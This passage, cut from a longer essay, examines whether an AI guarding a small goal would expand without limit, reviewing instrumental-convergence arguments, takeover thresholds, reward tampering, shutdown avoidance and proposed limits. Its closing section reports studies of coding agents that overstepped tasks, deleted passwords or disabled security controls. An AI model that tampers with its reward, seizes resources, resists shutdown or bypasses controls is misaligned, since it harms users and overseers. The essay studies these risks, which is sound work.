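| 72% | 36,000 km | 90 | 72 | 162 |
| 90% | 24,000 km | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| 100% | None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In this example, exposure is greatest at about 72% control, rather than at half, because threats from inside keep increasing after the border begins to shrink. At 100%, no outsiders remain, but everyone who might cause trouble is an insider, and a wall cannot shut them out.

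The best course depends on how much of the Earth's surface the protector already controls. If it controls half, taking the rest would reduce the total from 150 incidents a year to 100, although the total would rise before it fell. If it controls 1%, taking the rest would raise the total from 21 to 100. Total control would be better than holding 1% only if insiders across the whole Earth caused fewer than about 20 incidents a year.

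The result depends on the Earth being round and closed. On an endless flat plane, the border would keep growing with the radius instead of shrinking on the far side, as it does on Earth. A protector who controlled the whole Earth would still face the threat of asteroids.

The picture also leaves out how the guards are funded. When a territory grows from 1% to 10% of the surface, its area increases tenfold but its border only triples. A ruler who pays for guards by taxing the land could afford more of them per kilometre of border as the territory grew. A protector with a fixed number of guards would have the fewest per kilometre when the territory covered half the surface, because the border is longest then.

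Real borders follow rivers and mountains, which can make a larger territory easier to hold than a smaller one. People beyond the border may form alliances as they see it approaching, making each kilometre of it more dangerous. Hackers can attack without crossing the border on the ground.

Counting every incident equally is also misleading. When the cap covers half the Earth, its border is about 10,000 km from the centre. A raid on the border may do no harm to a vault at the centre. It matters to the vault's protector only if it weakens the vault's defences or the protector has come to value the land in between.

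## The argument that an AI guarding one small thing would expand without limit

The governments and owners in the earlier examples usually had a reason to stop expanding, because at some point another buffer would take more resources than it saved. Some AI researchers argue that a capable AI system might never reach that point, even if its only task were to look after one small object. It would keep taking resources and removing threats because each step would make success slightly more likely.

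### The broom, the camera and the red car

Nate Soares illustrates the argument with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that gives an outcome a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and picks the actions with the highest expected score. If the program calculates a 99.9% chance that the cauldron is full and the broom has buckets to spare, the broom will keep pouring, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. More water could raise the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999. The broom keeps going even though the task looks limited, since extra water earns nothing once the cauldron is full.

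*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent that learns its goal from rewards. In a simpler version that Cohen and Hutter gave in The Conversation, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the agent sees the number through a camera. The box and the camera image have always shown the same number, so the agent can't tell which one its reward depends on. It can find out by writing a different number on a piece of paper and putting it in front of the camera. Its reward matches the paper, so it then tries to make the camera register a 1 for ever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera, so the agent competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

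Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their 2025 book. An AI that cared only about keeping one car red could spend extra energy checking that it was red and building defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. An AI that wanted to defend something forever would have a reason to prepare for aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

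These examples share four premises:

1. Success is never certain.
2. More resources or more control can always make success more likely.
3. The agent ranks its options only by the probability of success.
4. Expansion costs the agent nothing it values, and adds no risk as great as the risk it removes.

If all four premises hold, the agent will expand for as long as it can. Each premise is true of some possible agents, so the argument depends on whether all four would be true of the same agent.

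### A probability that never reaches one

An agent in the physical world can always be wrong about something, because sensors fail and memories can be faulty. But uncertainty gives it a reason to act only if acting could still change the result. Suppose the cauldron has to be full at noon. After noon, the broom could check its records again and become more confident that the cauldron was full, but it can't change whether it was. If its score depends on the cauldron rather than on its confidence, checking again won't raise the score.

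A defender of the argument can reply that the broom's clock might be wrong. If there is one chance in a trillion that noon hasn't come yet, another bucket has a tiny expected benefit, which is enough for an agent with nothing else to do. A deadline therefore stops the broom reliably only if the broom also gives some weight to the water, its own effort or the state of the floor. An agent that scores itself on its confidence that the cauldron is full, instead of on whether it is full, has no natural stopping point.

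Rounding would not reliably stop the expansion. A computer that stores the probability of success in the usual 64-bit format rounds it to exactly 1 once failure becomes less likely than about one in 18 quadrillion. But the designers might have stored the probability of failure instead, and the same format can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁰⁷. Even an agent whose score did round to 1 would only be indifferent to further expansion and would still have no reason to stop.

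### What more resources can buy

Extra resources usually bring diminishing returns, but these do not stop an agent that has no other use for the resources. Suppose the broom's chance of failure is 0.1%, and each tenfold increase in its resources halves that chance. With ten billion times as much, it would still fail about once in a million attempts, so it could still benefit from more. But an owner who would lose $1,000 if the cauldron were not full should pay at most $1 to remove the original risk, so the stopping rule for spending would apply almost immediately.

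Part of the risk may also be impossible to remove, and an agent that knew it had removed the rest would gain nothing by expanding further. But it would rarely know this, and finding out might take more telescopes and computers.

More resources can also add risks. A warehouse of spare paint and fuel next to the car is a fire hazard, and every extra machine can break down. An agent can avoid some of these risks by storing the resources elsewhere or leaving them alone, but it then has another place to look after.

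The time horizon matters more than any of these. If the car has to stay red forever instead of until Friday, the chance of success without further action may drop from 99.9% to close to zero.

### Regions that never disturb one another

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to put the motive to take resources on a mathematical footing. Their model universe consists of *n* regions. The agent chooses an action *a_i* in each region at each step, and if the region's present state is *s_i*, its next state is

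*T_i*(*a_i*, *s_i*).

The agent also divides a pool of resources, which can include energy, materials and technology, among the regions. Some actions require certain resources, some use resources up, and some produce more. The agent gives the final state of each region a score *U_i*(*s_i*), adds the scores and follows the plan with the highest total.

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. It may still act there to gain resources for use elsewhere. Let *u* be the best total it can achieve in the other regions with no additional resources. Suppose it can take resources from the indifferent region without permanently reducing its own stock, and that these would be enough to carry out a plan elsewhere that scores more than *u*. According to Theorem 2, every optimal plan then takes resources from the indifferent region.

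Theorem 3 covers a region the agent cares about only slightly. If the region's best and worst states differ in score by Δ, every optimal plan takes resources from it whenever those resources make possible a plan that scores more than *u* + Δ. A weak preference about a region therefore doesn't protect it from an agent with enough to gain elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with the *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a row of symbols. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and leaves an X that nothing can change. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s, with a weight for each region. Suppose there are two regions of four symbols, the agent starts without energy, and it gives a weight of 1 to the first region and 0 to the second:

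| | First region | Second region | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0000 | 1010 | 0 |
| Best result using only the first region | 11XX | 1010 | 2 |
| Best result using both | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |

In the second row, the agent has to burn half of the region it values to improve the other half. With fuel from the second region, it can improve all of the first, so it burns everything in the second. If each 1 in the second region had weight *w*, that region's best and worst states would differ by 4*w*, and Theorem 3 would guarantee interference as long as 4 > 2 + 4*w*, or *w* < 0.5.

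The physicist Frank Tipler argued that powerful AI systems would leave people alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take resources from both places. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, but every square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. They expect such an agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

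But a guard's situation differs from the example. If the first region starts as 1111, like a car that is already red, no plan can improve it, and Theorems 2 and 3 don't apply. The agent might still burn the second region, since it would lose nothing by doing so, but it doesn't need to.

In the Bit Universe, only the agent can turn a 1 into anything else. In the general model, a region might deteriorate by itself, but its next state never depends on the state of any other region. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Nobody in the second region can paint the car in the first, so the agent has no distant threat to suppress. The theorems therefore prove that the agent has a motive to take resources under certain conditions, but not that it has a motive to control the sources of disturbances. The model also has no chance events, so it lacks the tiny remaining doubt that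 drives the broom.

### What a model of threats would need

A model of the second motive would need regions that can damage one another, some element of chance, and a way to weaken disturbances at the target. Suppressing a source would also have to carry risks of its own, because people might resist. Suppose, for illustration, that a source sends something harmful with probability *q* in a given year, the target's walls let a share *w* of it through, and an attempt to suppress the source leads to the loss of the target with probability *r*. If suppression otherwise works completely, an agent that cares only about the target will suppress the source when

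*q* × *w* > *r*.

If *q* is 1%, *r* is 0.0001 and the walls let through one harmful event in ten, the source causes a loss with probability 0.001, and suppressing it is worthwhile. If the walls let through only one event in 1,000, that probability falls to 0.00001, and the agent does better to leave the source alone. Good local defence therefore gives the agent less reason to suppress sources, but if *r* is zero, it will suppress every source however thick the walls are. In this model, the case for unlimited suppression depends on the fourth premise.

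*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes this second motive directly, but as a design problem and without proving a theorem. Its example is an agent that runs a car factory and might tamper with the sensor that counts the cars. The designer adds a penalty for any breach of the agent's protected core. If the penalty is huge, a capable agent will move all its resources from making cars to protecting the core from natural disasters and human attackers. The paper proposes capping the reward for making cars and setting the penalty just high enough to cancel the most the agent could gain by cheating, so that the agent still has a reason to make cars.

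### Other things the agent might value

The third premise makes the agent care about nothing except success. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of AI often merge:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
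- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. To argue that an AI would cause a catastrophe in pursuing its goal, someone has to show that it would give far too little weight to the harm, or would value the goal so highly that the gains it could achieve would outweigh the harm.

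Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with mixed motives would still use all remaining resources for a single unsatisfied preference, even if many others were satisfied. They compare it to people, who stop wanting more oxygen once they have enough but whose preferences as a whole remain insatiable because they also want wealth or a better world.

That is right about preferences unrelated to expansion, but a preference against harming people is different because every harmful step of expansion violates it. Suppose an agent's score is the probability that the car stays red minus a penalty for harm to people. If the probability is already 0.999, all further expansion can add at most 0.001, so the agent would never gain by causing harm with a penalty above 0.001. Even a weak preference against harm can therefore be enough to restrain a guard that is already doing well. Theorem 3 gives the same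 threshold, since it guarantees interference only when the gain exceeds the value the agent places on what is in the region it would strip.

The difficulty is making sure that the AI has the scruple and that it covers the right things. If the developers leave out a harm, the AI gets no penalty for causing it, as with the flood on the workshop floor in *Fantasia*. Thorstad thinks that language models are less prone to this than systems with a hand-written goal, because they have absorbed much moral understanding. When Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence of understanding, but a model's answer to an obvious moral question is weak evidence of how it would act during a long task when nobody asks.

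Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that under most ways of shuffling rewards among the possible outcomes, an optimal agent keeps its options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland, so developers could remove the danger by offering it. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, then counting the available states is a poor way to predict behaviour in the original case too. How an agent would act if its values were shuffled is also little evidence of the values that its training actually produced.

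These objections do little to weaken the red car argument, because it specifies the goal instead of counting over all possible goals. But the distinction between a useful step and a catastrophic one does apply to it.

### A weak bias

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines what can be predicted about a superintelligent agent whose desires were chosen at random. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow finds that when the agent has more options or faces a series of choices, it leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards choices that lead to more choices later and, in many situations, towards keeping its present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

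The biases that do exist may be very small. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still isn't likely to say either. A bias towards more choices can also lead an agent into danger. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, an agent with random desires will often play.

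A guard's desires are not random, so these averages cannot predict what it will do. Gallow's point about the downsides of pursuing resources is more relevant. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources is irrational because it delays the milk. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because it would take time and might fail. The broom has no deadline and nothing better to do. Giving it a deadline or something it would rather do would give it a reason to stop early.

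### The risk of reaching for more

An agent that tries to seize resources may fail, and people may then shut it down. Suppose a guard assigned to keep a car red has a 99.9% chance of success if it stays within its task. If a takeover would make success practically certain but a failed attempt would leave no chance of it, the guard should try only if the takeover has more than a 99.9% chance of working. If a failed attempt would still leave a 90% chance of keeping the car red, the takeover needs more than a 99% chance of working, because (0.999 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.99.

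An agent with a harder goal has less to lose by attempting a takeover. If it has a 1% chance of success without one, an attempt with a 2% chance of working is an improvement. The red car is a striking example because guarding it is such a modest task, but that also gives the AI a strong reason for caution if it only has to guard the car for a short time. An AI defending something until the end of time is more like the agent with the 1% chance.

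The guard could also expand gradually, through many steps that each seem safe. It might buy a better lock, then rent a server, then acquire a stake in the paint factory. But with only 0.001 left to gain, the whole series is a mistake if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of provoking a response that makes the guard lose the car.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a compatible result with a more general model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. On some definitions of "wider", an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But many positions can't be ranked in a way that would predict the choice.

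For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding that one. If it likes only one outcome, it prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. Predicting which position an agent would seek therefore requires knowing which outcomes it likes. The guard of a red car is more like the first agent, since most futures suit it and it mainly needs to avoid a few bad ones.

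The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option is better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most of these agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would require very large sacrifices. The theory predicts much less about how agents will behave in a world with many powerful agents, where none can come close to total control. In the sphere illustration, too, only complete control removed the outside threats.

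Cohen and Hutter explicitly make a related assumption, that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in head-to-head competition. If an AI could take control with almost no risk of failure, the main obstacle to the fourth premise would disappear, and even a guard that already had a 99.9% chance of success would gain by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might be a threat even if they left the AI alone, because they could build a rival superintelligence. The guard's long-run chance of success would then be lower than it looked, which would give it more reason to act early.

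The argument is strongest for an agent with an unlimited time horizon, no scruples about expanding, and an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Without that advantage, a guard with a short-term task usually has more to lose than to gain by expanding.

### Limits on effort

Developers could try to build an agent that stops when it has done enough. The simplest method is to cap its reward, but the broom's score already has a maximum of 1, and it keeps working to raise its chance of reaching that maximum. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that a cap may need to apply to total reward instead of the reward at each step. An agent limited to a reward of 1 per day can still increase its total by making sure it keeps running.

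Another method is a threshold, under which the broom gets full marks once it is 95% sure that the cauldron is full. When asked about this idea, Yudkowsky said that he knew of no predictable failure from it, but he doubted that adjusting the surface goal would settle what happens inside the whole system. The exact rule matters, because a broom that has to get as close to 95% as possible without exceeding it might seize control of its surroundings to calculate the odds precisely. If it reached 97%, it could add a device that lets the filling go ahead only 97.9% of the time, to bring the odds just under 95%. A threshold also does little to limit a very long task. A 95% chance of keeping a car red for a million years allows an average of only one failure in about 20 million years.

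The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that an agent could *satisfice*, or accept any plan that is good enough. A satisficing broom might fill the cauldron once and stop. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal would also be good enough, and satisficing gives the broom no reason to prefer the first plan.

A *quantilizer*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a human worker might take. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top share, say the best 1%. An action that makes up one in a million of the collection then has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being picked, however highly it ranks. The chance of a bizarre plan therefore stays low if such plans are rare in the collection.

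The protection weakens with repetition. If the quantilizer made 1,000 choices independently, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the overall chance would be about 10%. The protection also depends on starting with a safe collection of actions. If one in 1,000 of the original actions is catastrophic, selecting from the top 1% can raise the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Taking a larger share would be safer, but the agent would perform more like the average worker. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, including quantilizers, imitating people and planning only for the short term, and have concerns about all of them.

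Another proposal, from the online discussion *Laziness in AI*, is to penalize the agent for the energy it uses or the computation that goes into a plan, so that it would prefer simple plans. If each kilowatt-hour lowers the broom's score by 0.000001, the broom will stop once another kilowatt-hour would raise the probability of success by less than that. This restores something like the stopping rule. But harm and energy use are only loosely related. Sending a blackmail letter takes very little electricity, and an agent could get other people to supply the power if the penalty covered only its own consumption.

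A broader penalty would cover every large effect on the world, if anyone could define it. *AI alignment*, on the website Arbital, lists defining such a penalty among the open problems. One of its examples is an AI that can paint all cars pink without then filling all of the universe it can reach with pink cars.

A different approach is to give the AI what it wants if that takes few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers do this as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. Suppose an AI wants a high reward on each task and doesn't care about anything afterwards. If the developers reliably give it that reward, it gains little from a takeover. It might give up a guaranteed reward only if a takeover had a better than 99% chance of getting it the same reward. But if it thinks there is only a 90% chance that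 the developers will keep their promise, that threshold falls to about 89%.

Redwood Research acknowledges that this method could fail if the AI hides more ambitious preferences, because satisfying its modest ones could leave the ambitious ones to determine what it does. The AI might also work less hard once it has its reward. The method isn't a permanent solution for systems much more powerful than humanity. It suits short-term preferences, such as wanting a car to be red this week, much better than permanent ones, such as wanting it to be red for ever.

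Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any limit of this kind would last. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a planner that pushes the world in one direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the same website, adds that companies have little commercial reason to build lazy AI. The commercial argument is only partly convincing, because customers dislike agents that run up bills or rearrange their files. The structural argument draws on the failures of past proposals. Those failures are a reason for pessimism, and nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory design for the suspend button, but no theorem rules out a stable limit.

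### When agents exceed a narrow task

AI agents already do more than people ask. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (*Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026) gave ordinary requests to four AI agents that write and run software. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something outside the request or read sensitive files without permission. In one task, the user asked for a general tidy-up of a folder that contained two junk files and the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

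Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents in the three products that let them act freely went too far in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the underlying model. In the product that stops to ask before continuing, agents went too far in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The rate for the same model ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. In a smaller comparison using one product, agents went too far in none of the runs when the request stated what they could touch, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. All the scenarios contained traps, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

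Users have reported similar behaviour. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that people described online, 7.5% of reports involved an agent that went beyond its task, and 1.3% involved one that bypassed or disabled a security control to carry on. In another 0.6%, an agent exceeded its authority when it delegated work, for example by giving other agents more access than they needed. This last failure resembles the problem with satisficing on a small scale. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent with a well-meaning user exceeded its instructions, and builds a set of tests from them. Most of the kinds of pressure in those tests could arise in an agent's normal work.

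The evidence suggests that a narrow task doesn't reliably keep an agent within narrow bounds, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent would expand without limit. Deleting too many files looks like a misjudgement about permission, and none of these studies measured whether agents gathered resources to raise a 99.9% chance of success. A direct test would give an agent a task it had almost certainly completed already, leave spare money and computing power within reach, and record whether it stopped.
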